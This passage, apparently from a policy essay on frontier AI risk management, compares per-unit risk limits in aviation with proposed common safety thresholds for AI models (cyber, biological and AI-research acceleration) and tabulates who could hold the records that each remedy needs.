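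Older industries have numerical limits on risk, but many apply per unit of activity. In American aviation, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The total risk can still rise as people fly more. Authorities can count flight-hours, but nobody can count how often people use a downloaded model.

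### Common thresholds

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds for every company and a shared way of measuring them. Companies could still adopt stricter thresholds. The releases of April 2026 are the clearest argument for this. GPT-5.5 crossed OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk, and the company added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

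Their lowest cyber threshold would require stronger safeguards for both models. A model crosses it when its completion rate on the simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval is above zero. The test has a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts chosen in advance. A single success is enough to cross the threshold, although they use the lower end of the interval to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result. More attempts therefore make crossing more likely. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts would cross the threshold in about 18% of tests with ten attempts and 87% of tests with a hundred.

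For biological risk, Anterola and colleagues could not set a threshold, because there is no existing test that covers the whole process, has been validated across companies and is still hard enough for current models. For AI that speeds up AI research, they propose a threshold that is met when progress runs at least five times faster than an earlier trend for three months or more.

That last rule deals with both a moving baseline and splitting. The trend comes from a fixed period, such as 2018 to 2024. If assessors kept updating the period, steady acceleration would raise the trend too, and they might never see a break. When a company releases models less than three months apart, the assessor compares the newest with a model older than its immediate predecessor. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6, so Anterola and colleagues compared it with Opus 4.5 instead. Mythos Preview's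 rate of improvement was about 2.7 times the older trend, well below the threshold.

Common thresholds are a better defence against a sudden collapse than against slow accumulation. If every company must add safeguards at the same point, a defector can't lower that point. But a threshold for individual models doesn't limit how many models can fall just below it, so all twelve models in the first example could still pass. No one can yet enforce these thresholds, either. California's SB 53, for instance, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared standard.

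### Who could keep the records

The remedies need different information, and no single company has enough of it for most of them.

| Remedy | Source of the proposal | Information needed | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute and marginal figures together | Anthropic's rules, in the form of ratings | Expected harm with and without the release, against a stated baseline | The developer, with an outside reviewer |
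| Periodic review of the total | Tse and colleagues for each developer; the industry-wide version is original | Results for all leading models on the same tests, and the state of defences | A government institute such as AISI |
| Limit on the rate of increase | Original | The same results at regular intervals, from a fixed starting date | A regulator, ideally under an international agreement |
| Shared risk budget | Original, extending *CENTRY* | A tolerable total, each release's share, and which models people still use | A regulator able to refuse a release |
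| Common thresholds | Anterola and colleagues | Standard tests, and evidence of how well safeguards restrict access | Outside auditors now, an oversight body later |

For hosted models, evidence about safeguards is the hardest to obtain. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm, before subtracting any benefit to defenders. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a company would have to cut misusers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public. They call these figures illustrative. An auditor checking whether a company had achieved this would need to know how often people pass identity checks under false pretences, take over other customers' accounts or get around the company's monitoring.

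A public institute could start with open-weight models, because it can download and test them without a company's permission. It could run the same tests on each new release and publish the total change in results since a fixed starting date alongside the change from the previous release. This would show whether small increases had added up to a large one, though it would not measure the total risk.
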